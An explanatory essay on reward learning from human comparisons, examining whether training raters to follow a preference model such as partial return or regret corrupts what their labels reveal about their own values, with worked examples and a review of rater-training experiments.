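# Whether training human raters to fit a preference model corrupts the evidence about their values

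## Why raters are trained to fit a preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for teaching a computer system, or agent, to behave as people want when nobody can write a formula for what they want. People compare samples of the agent's behaviour, an algorithm estimates what they value from their answers, and the agent learns to produce more of it. Developers have used RLHF to train game-playing programs, simulated robots and the large language models behind chatbots.

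An algorithm cannot observe what a rater (the person who makes the comparisons) cares about. It must infer this from the rater's choices, using an assumed rule that connects the two. There is evidence that people often do not follow the rule most of these algorithms assume, and some researchers have proposed training people to follow it. This raises the question of whether trained raters' answers are still evidence about their values.

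### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work follows. As the agent acts in its environment, the program selects pairs of segments, short stretches of behaviour that lasted one to two seconds in the paper's experiments. A rater watches both segments and says which is better or that they are equally good. The recorded answer is the label. If the rater declines to compare them, the pair is dropped from the data. The program uses the labels to estimate a reward function, which scores how good each step of behaviour is, and the agent trains to collect as much of this estimated reward as it can. The program then takes new segments from the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The raters in 2017 were contractors who did not need to understand the algorithm. They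 read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

To get from labels to a reward function, the program needs a preference model, an assumption about how a reward function produces labels. The usual one gives each segment a score *s* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − s(B)]))

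Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Researchers fit the reward function by maximum likelihood. For any candidate reward function, the preference model gives the probability of every label in the dataset, and the program searches for the candidate that makes the recorded labels most probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A label to which the candidate gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a label to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed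 a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one segment is far better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same fit for language models, with two responses instead of two segments, and calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences.

### Three ways to score a segment

The logistic formula leaves open what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, and most of their successors have done the same. The partial return doesn't account for where a segment starts or ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the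 crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Two further scores repair this, and both need some vocabulary from reinforcement learning. The value V(x) of a situation x is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Q(x, a) is the total that it can expect if it takes action a in situation x and acts as well as possible afterwards. For a segment that runs from situation x₀ to situation xₙ with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the definitions are:

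- partial return = r₁ + … + rₙ
- regret = the sum, over all actions in the segment, of V(x) − Q(x, a)
- change in expected return = (r₁ + … + rₙ) + V(xₙ) − V(x₀)

Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. It is zero when every decision was optimal and positive otherwise. Because lower regret is better, the regret model uses negative regret as the segment's score.

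When every action has one certain result, regret equals the change in expected return with its sign reversed. Q(x, a) is then the reward for the step plus the value of the next situation, so the values of the situations in between cancel, leaving V(x₀) − (r₁ + … + rₙ) − V(xₙ). The two models therefore predict the same labels. Their predictions can differ when the result of an action depends on chance.

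*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with a lottery ticket. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision. To use invented figures, if a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1,000, a buyer loses $1 on average.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
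|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket, wins and collects | +998 | +998 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and wins; the clip ends before the payout | −2 | +998 | 1 |

A rater who judges outcomes will pick the winner over the person who stayed at home, while one who judges decisions will pick the person who stayed at home and call the winner and the loser equal. Both may feel the same about money but differ in their reporting rule, the way a rater actually turns what they care about into a label. An algorithm that assumes one rule when the rater uses the other will infer the wrong values.

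Knox and colleagues tested which rule people follow when nobody instructs them in one, using 1,812 usable labels from 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid in which roads cost money, coins earned a little, the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. They then compared pairs of short routes. Because the experimenters had taught the workers these rewards, they could calculate each route's partial return and regret and test how well each predicted the labels. Regret predicted them better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the workers tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more.

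So regret fits better, but neither model fits closely, since both losses are much closer to the loss from random guessing than to zero. Some of that loss may be noise. The grid was also deterministic, so the data cannot distinguish regret from change in expected return.

### What a wrong preference model does

A preference model is misspecified when it differs from the raters' reporting rule. The fitting step doesn't correct for the difference, so it carries over into the estimated reward function. In the car example, suppose a rater picks the scrape because the car gets out of danger, but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm can then make that label probable only by estimating more total reward for the steps that include the scrape than for the steps towards the wall.

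It is unclear how much harm it does to assume the wrong preference model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when labels follow regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q(x, a) − V(x), and treats it as a reward. With a perfect estimate this does no damage, because the best behaviour under the advantage is also the best under the true reward. Errors in real estimates, however, can arbitrarily push the agent towards finishing its task early or never finishing it. Using the estimate as a reward led to different performance from simply taking the action with the highest estimate in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. The paper concludes that the mistake is not ruinous on average, which would help explain why partial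 return has worked so well in practice, but still warns against relying on it. The labels came from a program that followed the regret model, so the result covers only this mismatch and not the way real raters label.

Theoretical results are more pessimistic for a related problem, inferring rewards from what people do instead of from their comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) contains a similar worst-case result, but also experiments in which the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. The experiments matter more for practice, and they suggest that narrowing the gap between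 model and rater helps, whether the model or the rater changes.

### Changing the model or changing the raters

The descriptive remedy is to find a model that fits people better. The regret model was one attempt. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes another, in which raters judge a segment by its partial return plus the return they believe will follow it, whether or not that belief is correct. *SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model is demanding for raters, who must know or be able to estimate how good each action was compared with the best one, and proposes a model between partial return and regret.

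The prescriptive remedy is to keep the preference model unchanged and get people to fit it. In 2022, Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. The 2023 paper called for research on how to do this. In response, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing raters the relevant score, training them to work it out, and rewording the question. Their stated aim is to change how people use their reward function when they answer, without changing the reward function itself.

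Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for training raters to fit a model rather than continuing to search for a better one. One is that no model will fit people's answers exactly, because people differ from one another and their answers depend on influences that are hard to model. This is surely right, but trained raters will not follow a model perfectly either, so the argument supports training as a supplement to a good model more than as a substitute for one. They present training as compatible with whatever model a designer picks.

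The other reason is that a designer may want labels that follow a different rule from the one people already use, because that rule permits simpler algorithms, needs fewer labels or carries a mathematical guarantee. This reason would hold even if someone had a perfect description of how everybody answers. Partial return, for example, is simple to compute because the program just adds up the rewards. Under the regret model, the program must also estimate the best achievable behaviour for each candidate reward function, and must repeat the estimate whenever the candidate changes.

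Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels generated by it are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They prove that regret is identifiable and that partial return may not be. In one of their counterexamples, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is the better choice if the prize exceeds 10. A rater who follows partial return without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these labels can show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who follows regret ranks the gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11, even in the clip where the gamble loses, and ranks the safe action higher when the prize is 9.

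A second failure can occur without a gamble. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, we can add 2 points to every step without changing the labels that partial return predicts, because two segments of equal length gain the same amount. But the agent now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

These proofs assume unlimited labels that follow the model in question. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has a motive to train raters towards regret. A designer who wants easy computation has a motive to train them towards partial return, which untrained raters seem to follow less closely than regret. In both cases, the choice of target comes from the designer's aims and not from the raters.

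The differences between these preference models matter most for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving a route, controlling a robot or holding a long conversation. They mostly disappear when raters compare single responses, as in most work on language models. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that when each segment is one step long, the standard procedure for language models follows from either partial return or regret. The program fits the same function to the same labels and picks responses in the same way under both models. Only the interpretation of the function differs, as a reward under partial return or an advantage under regret. A buyer of single-response comparisons therefore has little reason to ask which preference model the raters learned, but may have good reason to ask what else their training contained.

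The prescriptive remedy is meant to change only how raters report their values, but the training may also change those values or lead raters to ignore them. The labels would then fit the preference model well, and the learner would infer from them mainly what the trainers had taught.

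## The argument that trained labels return the learner's own assumptions

The worry about trained raters rests on a short argument.

1. A label depends on the rater's values, on their reporting rule and on whatever the training supplied.
2. The learner receives only the labels. It has no separate record of the values, the rule or the lesson.
3. Different combinations of values, rule and lesson can produce the same labels.
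4. High conformance, a close match between the labels and the preference model, is therefore compatible with two histories. The rater's values may have passed through the training intact, or the labels may express the trainers' values instead, which is substitution.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that labels depend on raters' beliefs about the agent as well as their values. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the finished agent to drive perfectly has reason to prefer the cliff road, while a rater with the same values who expects it to make mistakes has reason to prefer the longer one. In the paper's human study, priming people to think differently about the agent's abilities significantly changed their labels. So even a trainer's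 passing remark about how good the agent is could change a rater's labels without changing the rater's values.

Conformance can be measured in two ways, and neither distinguishes between the two histories. In a laboratory, experimenters can teach subjects a reward function and compare their labels with what the preference model predicts for it. A subject who has completely adopted that function gets the best possible result. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the raters' reward function, so a designer compares the labels with the predictions of whichever reward function fits them best. This measures how well some reward function explains the labels, but it doesn't show whose reward function it is.

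### An example with coins

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate their preference models with a delivery van that pays 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points at the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose that a coin vanishes once the van takes it (in their actual experiment coins stayed in place), and that the van starts 5 moves from the goal. Driving straight there is worth 50 − 5 = 45. A rater compares two segments:

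- Segment A takes 3 moves, collects 2 coins and ends 6 moves from the goal. Its partial return is −3 + 2 = −1. The best possible total after this beginning is −1 + 44 = 43, so its regret is 2.
- Segment B takes 3 moves, collects no coins and ends 2 moves from the goal. Its partial return is −3. The best possible total is still −3 + 48 = 45, so its regret is 0.

A rater who really values a coin at +1 and follows the regret model picks B 88% of the time, because B leads by 2 points.

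Now suppose that the learner assumes partial return, is given the penalty for each move and must estimate only the value of a coin, *w*. It scores A at −3 + 2*w* and B at −3, which gives B a lead of −2*w*. A lead of 2 would produce the 88% rate, so the learner estimates *w* = −1, which means that the rater dislikes coins, although they actually like them. A rater who truly dislikes coins (*w* = −1) and follows partial return would score A at −5 and B at −3, and would also pick B 88% of the time.

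If the learner uses the regret model instead, the regret of A is 4 − 2*w*, and a lead of 2 for B implies *w* = +1. This is right for the coin-liker who follows regret, but the learner is now wrong about the coin-disliker who follows partial return.

Training can correct the inference. If the coin-liker learns to judge by partial return, A scores 2 points higher than B, and the rater picks B only 12% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return then correctly estimates *w* = +1. But suppose the researchers train the coin-disliker by marking practice answers with their own reward function, which values coins at +1. This rater also learns to pick A, so the learner estimates *w* = +1 for someone who dislikes coins.

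| Rater | How the rater answers | Picks B | Coin value estimated under partial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coins (+1) | By regret | 88% | −1 (wrong) |
| Dislikes coins (−1) | By partial return | 88% | −1 (right) |
| Likes coins (+1) | By partial return, after training | 12% | +1 (right) |
| Dislikes coins (−1) | By the researchers' partial return, after training | 12% | +1 (wrong) |

The fit is equally good in every row. With enough labels on this pair, the average loss in each is about 0.37, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

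A single pair is weak evidence, but more pairs would distinguish the two untrained raters. Suppose segment C consists of 3 moves away from the goal and segment D of 3 moves towards it, with no coins in either. Both have a partial return of −3, so a rater who follows partial return picks each half the time, however they value coins. C has a regret of 6 and D has none, so a rater who follows regret picks D more than 99% of the time. A learner that assumed partial return would fit the second rater's labels badly, which would give its designer reason to doubt the assumption.

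Collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two trained raters, because both score each segment by adding up the same points and so give the same label on every possible comparison.

### Four ways for training to spoil the evidence

The coin-disliker who learns to pick A shows that training can invalidate an inference about a rater's values without worsening the preference model's fit. At least four things can go wrong, and they need different remedies.

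Teaching raters a preference model may also teach them values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had subjects label six practice pairs unaided, walked them through an example, and then had them label twelve more pairs, telling them after each whether their answer was correct. Marking these answers requires a reward function to score the segments. A rater who dislikes coins, picks B and learns that A was correct could conclude either that they should have ignored the distance to the goal or that they should have valued the coins. Subjects in the experiment faced no such conflict, because the experimenters had already taught them what coins were worth and wanted to recover that value from the labels. A developer training raters for a real product has no agreed reward function, so the correct answers would most likely come from its own staff. The developer could reduce this influence by choosing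 practice pairs in which the disputed feature doesn't vary. For example, C and D contain no coins, so they can teach partial return without suggesting what coins are worth.

Raters may also keep their own values but answer according to someone else's, and ordinary quality control gives them a reason to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that designers must choose whether to check annotations against their own "gold labels" and whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. A rater who wants to keep the work will try to predict what the designers would say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar filter, discarding the data of anyone who ever preferred a segment that ended with the van hitting a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, over one that did not. This made sense as an attention check, since the subjects had learned that hitting a sheep was bad.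 But if it were applied to people who bring their own values, the same filter would select those who already agree with the researchers.

There is some evidence that people will answer by a standard they only half accept. After the experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked trained subjects how often they had agreed that the path scoring higher on the measure they were taught is always the better one. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the ten subjects trained towards regret averaged 6.3 and the ten trained towards partial return averaged 4.2. Training still moved both groups' labels towards the model they had learned. This is only suggestive about values, because the question was about the rule rather than the worth of coins, and the groups were small. But if people will apply a rule they doubt, they could plausibly do the same with a reward.

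The preference model cannot represent some concerns, and training can teach raters to leave them out. All the preference models in question give each segment a single score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can capture circular preferences, where someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. People may also find two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a perfectly rational person who must choose between incomparable options will appear to have limited rationality. Other concerns are about many decisions taken together. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of a person who is asked how an automated system should choose whom to save in trolley cases. That person might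 want the system to save as many people as possible and also want proportionality across its decisions. A rater who sees one pair at a time may have no way to report the wish for proportionality.

A learner can recover some of the concerns that training removes from the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained some subjects towards partial return and told them not to pick a path merely because the van looked likely to score more later. That instruction removes a real concern, but once the learner has inferred the rewards, it can compute which positions lead to good scores. It has no comparable way to recover a wish for proportionality. Whether suppressing a concern loses information therefore depends on whether the learner could reconstruct that concern from the reward function that remains.

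Training can also hide evidence that the model is wrong. When untrained labels fit badly, a designer learns that people do not follow the assumed rule. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives a test for this. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two options' scores equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their chances of being chosen. If every option has a single score, the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons that returns to its starting point. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, which was enough to reject every possible set of scores at the 1% level. These labels therefore gave evidence against the model,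 although the misfit was small, weakened when ties counted as half a win each, and could come from pooling many people and prompts.

Raters who have learned to add up points and compare totals will pass the loop test whatever they value. A pass then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer evidence that the model describes how these people judge. Xing also shows that some biases pass the test perfectly. If raters add a fixed bonus to every answer in a familiar format, the bonus becomes part of the estimated score and can't be detected from the fit. A value absorbed from a lesson can behave in the same way. For the coin-disliker, the lesson in effect adds 2 to a coin worth −1, so the learner records +1.

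### The reply that only the expression of preferences changes

The main answer to all this is that training changes only how raters express their preferences, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend.

Such a change can happen because, as the lottery ticket showed, one attitude to money can produce different answers to different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting labels under several preference models, since answers about outcomes and answers about decisions give more information together than either does alone. The suggestion depends on both sets of answers coming from the same values, as they seem to in cases like the lottery and the coin-liker who learns partial return.

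So expression can change while values stay fixed. To conclude that it does so in a particular training programme, a defender needs several further assumptions:

- The rater has values on the matter before the training starts, and they are stable enough to survive being expressed in a new way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without any such values.
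- The rater can learn the rule from the lesson without also learning what to value.
- When the real labelling begins, the rater applies the rule to their own values and not to those of the trainers.
- Whatever the rater cares about fits into the kind of reward function that the learner can estimate.

The published experiments do not test these assumptions, because the experimenters assigned the values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every subject the game's reward function before any labelling. That function stayed fixed, and subjects would count as successes whether they adopted it as their own or merely applied it. The method aims to preserve people's own values, but the experiments have not yet shown that it does.

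Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider a related objection, that their interventions only helped subjects understand the taught reward function better. They answer that they had already used a comprehension test to exclude people who did not understand it. They also argue that a group with a better understanding of the rewards should have produced the best-fitting labels under both preference models, whereas each group's labels fitted best under the model it had learned. This is a good argument, and it makes it likely that the training taught a rule. But it does not rule out substitution, because training can teach a rule and supply values too, and this experiment supplied the values by design.

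### Untrained labels are ambiguous too

Defenders have a stronger argument, which is that if labels from trained raters fit more than one set of values, labels from untrained raters do too, so the objection applies equally to both.

The general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and only has to split this behaviour into *R* and *p*. Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour.

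Most such planners are absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three useless explanations come close to that minimum:

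- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Every explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A driver who steers towards coins may like coins and steer well, or hate coins and steer as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the true explanation is likely to be more complex than the useless ones, because it must include the strength of each human bias and when it operates. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are, and that observing behaviour cannot supply these.

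The result also applies to labels, because choosing between two segments is a form of behaviour, and a reporting rule turns values into labels just as a planner turns values into actions. Xing proves a version for comparisons. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default plus the difference in value multiplied by the attention the rater pays to that difference. The default covers habit, prior expectation and whatever catches the eye. For any labels and any proposed set of values, some choice of defaults makes the two agree.

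In the coin example, the log-odds of picking B over A are 2. This fits a rater who dislikes coins, with a difference in partial return of 2 and a default of 0, or one who likes coins, with a difference of −2 and a default of 4. The default of 4 has a natural meaning, because B ends 4 moves nearer to the goal than A does, and a rater who follows regret counts this. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether it is a bias to remove or a judgement to respect. Xing concludes that more labels, a larger neural network or a prior over rewards cannot settle the matter without added restrictions that distinguish values from attention and defaults.

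Researchers in other fields face the same problem and state their assumptions openly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists infer preferences from choices by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This assumption lets them answer questions they could not answer from the raw data alone. For example, Denmark's very high tax on new cars had hardly varied, but one team estimated car owners' preferences under it and used them to predict what would happen at other rates. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves the same dependence on assumptions. An observer who knows only that an agent is learning to perform well has, in general, no guarantee of recovering its full preferences. The error can be bounded if the observer also assumes that the agent chooses actions with logistic probabilities like those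 of the Bradley-Terry model.

This supports the defence of training in two ways. First, every inference from labels to values relies on an assumed rule connecting them, so even untrained labels are not pure evidence that training can only contaminate. A wrong rule can lead to serious errors, as Skalse and Abate warn for learning from actions. Second, the designer can pick a rule and teach it to raters instead of guessing which one they use, and this may make the assumption true.

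The ambiguity about trained raters is more worrying than the ambiguity about untrained ones. Misreading an untrained rater as badly as the theorem allows would mean taking seriously the idea that people hate everything they choose. The serious alternatives for untrained raters are a few plausible reporting rules, and further pairs such as C and D can distinguish some of them. With trained raters, it is plausible that people who were told coins are good answer as if coins were good, and no further pair can rule this out. Guessing the wrong rule for untrained raters can push the estimate in any direction, and a surprising result may prompt the designer to look again. Substitution pushes the estimate towards what the trainers already believed, so the result is unlikely to surprise anyone.

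In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case close to rater training. They imagine a person who behaves as usual when left alone but pursues some other reward once a machine has interfered with them. The person may be rational throughout and have come to want different things, or they may still want the same things but the machine has overridden their ability to act on them. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour before and after the interference. Similarly, a coin-disliker who picks A after training may have come to like coins or may only be doing what the course taught, and the learner receives the same labels either way. The rater would care about the difference, and so should a designer, because a rater who is only complying could still say so if asked.

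### What the argument proves

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a limit on inferring what someone prefers from an archive of observations. Suppose two possible worlds would produce any given archive with the same probability, but the right action differs between them. Any procedure that relies on the archive alone then has an error rate of at least one half in at least one of the worlds, however large the archive is.

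The two trained raters fit this description. In one world, a rater who likes coins applies partial return to their own values, and in the other, a rater who dislikes coins applies it to the researchers' values. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so a procedure that outputs "likes coins" with probability *q* in one world does so with probability *q* in the other. It is right with probability *q* in the first world and 1 − *q* in the second, and these cannot both exceed one half. The argument therefore proves that neither high conformance alone nor more labels collected from the same raters in the same way can show that training preserved the raters' values.

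The argument does not prove that substitution happens, or show how often. The bound describes the worse of two worlds and gives no probability for either. A designer with good reason to think that nearly everyone likes coins would usually be right to take the trained labels at face value, although that reason comes from outside the labels.

Nor does the argument prove that trained labels contain nothing about the rater. The coin-disliker in the example gave up their own view entirely, and real raters may give up only part of it. Suppose that a rater puts weight λ on the trainers' coin value of +1 and weight 1 − λ on their own value *v*. The learner then estimates

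*w* = λ + (1 − λ)*v*

and the fit is perfect whatever λ is. For someone with *v* = −1, the estimate is −1 if λ is 0, 0 if λ is one half, and +1 if λ is 1. Conformance gives no reading of λ. But unless λ is 1, two raters who took the same course and want different things will still give different labels. If their own coin values are 2 points apart and λ is one half, their estimates will be 1 point apart. Trained labels can therefore preserve the order of people's values while shifting all of them towards the trainers', and an average over many raters would keep the shift.

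Low conformance, meaning that labels fit the target model badly after training, still shows that the raters are not following the model. Estimates that assume they are following it deserve little trust, whether or not training changed the raters' values. A designer can therefore use low conformance to reject a dataset but needs more than high conformance to accept one. According to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, a direct and reliable statement of preference, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible can distinguish between possible worlds that would produce the same labels. For trained raters, this could mean asking people what they value before training, changing the values taught to see whether the labels change with them, or keeping contested values out of the practice material.

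## What the rater-training experiments found

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of their three methods: displaying scores, training raters and rewording the question. In the first version of the study, from January 2025, they called for a further test in which people learn a rule in one setting and apply it in another. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 adds that test and a second follow-up.

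Training moved labels a long way towards partial return. It moved them much less towards regret, which untrained raters already followed fairly closely.

### A game with assigned values

The researchers used the delivery game from the earlier study by Knox and colleagues. Besides the coins, destination and sheep described earlier, the map has brick roads, where the van loses 2 points per square instead of 1, and roadblocks, which take away 1 more point. Subjects learned the scoring by driving the van around practice maps that each introduced one or two features. They then compared segments of up to three moves on a map where bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to find.

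Economists have long done something similar to teaching people what to value. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help to develop and test theories of the wider economy. A theory of markets predicts prices from what goods are worth to buyers, but nobody can observe that worth directly. Smith's solution, called induced value, is for the experimenter to set it. An experimenter might promise to pay a buyer $5 for a token, so that if the buyer gets it for $3, they keep $2. If people prefer more money to less, and nothing else about the session matters much to them, the experimenter knows what the token is worth to the buyer and can check whether the market behaves as the theory predicts.

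The delivery game applies the same idea to labels. The researchers know what a coin is worth, so they can check which rule a subject's labels follow and whether a learner recovers the right rewards from them. They couldn't check either with people's own values.

Unlike Smith, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid subjects a flat fee, which was $5 in the first experiment, $7.50 in the training experiment and $3.75 in the wording experiment. Points in the game earned subjects no money, so their only reason to want coins was that the instructions called them good. The experiments therefore assigned values to subjects rather than inducing them through payment. A comprehension survey checked that subjects had accepted the assigned values. For example, one question was about the goal of the game, and only "to maximize profit" received full credit.

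Paying subjects by the point would have made the study a cleaner test of reporting rules, but it would not have revealed more about people's own values, because induced value works by giving people a reason to set those values aside. With or without such payment, the experiments test whether a learner can recover values that people have been given.

### How far the labels moved

The table shows the share of labels that agree with each target rule when it is applied without error, meaning that the segment with the better score always wins. Guessing would not necessarily score 50%, because raters could also answer that they had no preference.

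| Experiment | Target rule | People (treated / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
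| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New wording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Each row compares two randomly assigned groups of people. The study doesn't compare the same people's labels before and after training, so it doesn't directly measure how much any one person's labels changed.

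### Showing raters the score

In the first experiment, all subjects saw two scores, partial return and regret, while they learned to drive. The groups differed only in what they saw when they compared segments. One group saw each segment's partial return, a second saw its regret under the name "opportunity cost", and the control group saw only the routes. Every subject answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the scores. The groups that saw a score still agreed with it 20 to 27 percentage points more often than the control group did.

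This method can't be used on real problems, because calculating the scores requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. The researchers present it as a proof of concept. It shows that a number on the screen can change raters' labels even when nobody tells them to follow it. A company that shows its raters an automatic quality score may be changing their labels in the same way without intending to.

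### Training raters to use a rule

In the training experiment, subjects took a course instead of seeing the display. Subjects trained towards partial return learned to calculate a segment's "score so far". Those trained towards regret learned to calculate a "biggest possible final score", which is what the van has already earned plus the most it could still earn. Both segments in a pair started from the same place, so the one with the higher possible final score always had the lower regret. After the practice pairs and corrections described earlier, each subject labelled 50 pairs on a map they had not practised on.

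Agreement with partial return was 22 percentage points higher among people trained towards it than in the control group, while agreement with regret was about 7 points higher among people trained towards regret. Much of this difference arises because the control group's labels already agreed with regret 69% of the time, compared with 54% for partial return, so regret training had less room to increase agreement.

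Besides the course, the groups differed in the question they answered. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while subjects trained towards partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" Subjects trained towards regret answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score. The trained groups' questions have correct answers that anyone who knows the points can work out, so a subject could answer them all without having any preference.

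In the game, raters add up points that the researchers supplied. If the method were used with people's own values, raters would first have to decide how good or bad each thing in the segment is. The experiment shows that people can learn to add up the points, but it doesn't test that first step.

About a quarter of the labels still disagreed with the taught rule, even though the question named the quantity to compare. Some of these may be slips in arithmetic or attention, and others may reflect the raters' own judgement. Practice scores did not help to explain the disagreement. Subjects trained towards partial return all agreed with the rule equally often in the last six practice pairs, so their scores could not account for differences in their later labels. Among the ten trained towards regret, the correlation between practice and later agreement was −0.14, far from statistical significance.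 A sample of ten can't rule out a real relationship, but a designer shouldn't assume that a rater who passes the practice will follow the rule afterwards.

### Applying the rule in a new game

A developer who already knew the rewards in the target task would not need labels, so any practical course must teach the rule on one task and hope that raters apply it to another. The first follow-up tested this by training subjects on the delivery game as before, then introducing a second game in which a spaceship must reach Earth. The ship lost 5 points per square in ordinary space and 15 in asteroid fields. It gained 3 for gold nuggets and 50 for reaching Earth, and lost 1 for space junk and 100 for the worst ending. The control group learned both games but was not taught any rule.

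Training on partial return carried over well. Agreement with that model was 86% among trained subjects and 60% in the control group. Training on regret did not carry over, with 72.6% agreement after training and 72.9% without it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training tired people out, since regret is harder to calculate and subjects had to learn a second game afterwards. The survey results are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), subjects trained towards regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained towards partial return. They also rated their ability to work out their score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so difficulty with the calculation seems a better explanation than exhaustion. The researchers suggest teaching regret through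 quick intuitive judgements instead, as untrained people seem to follow it without calculating anything.

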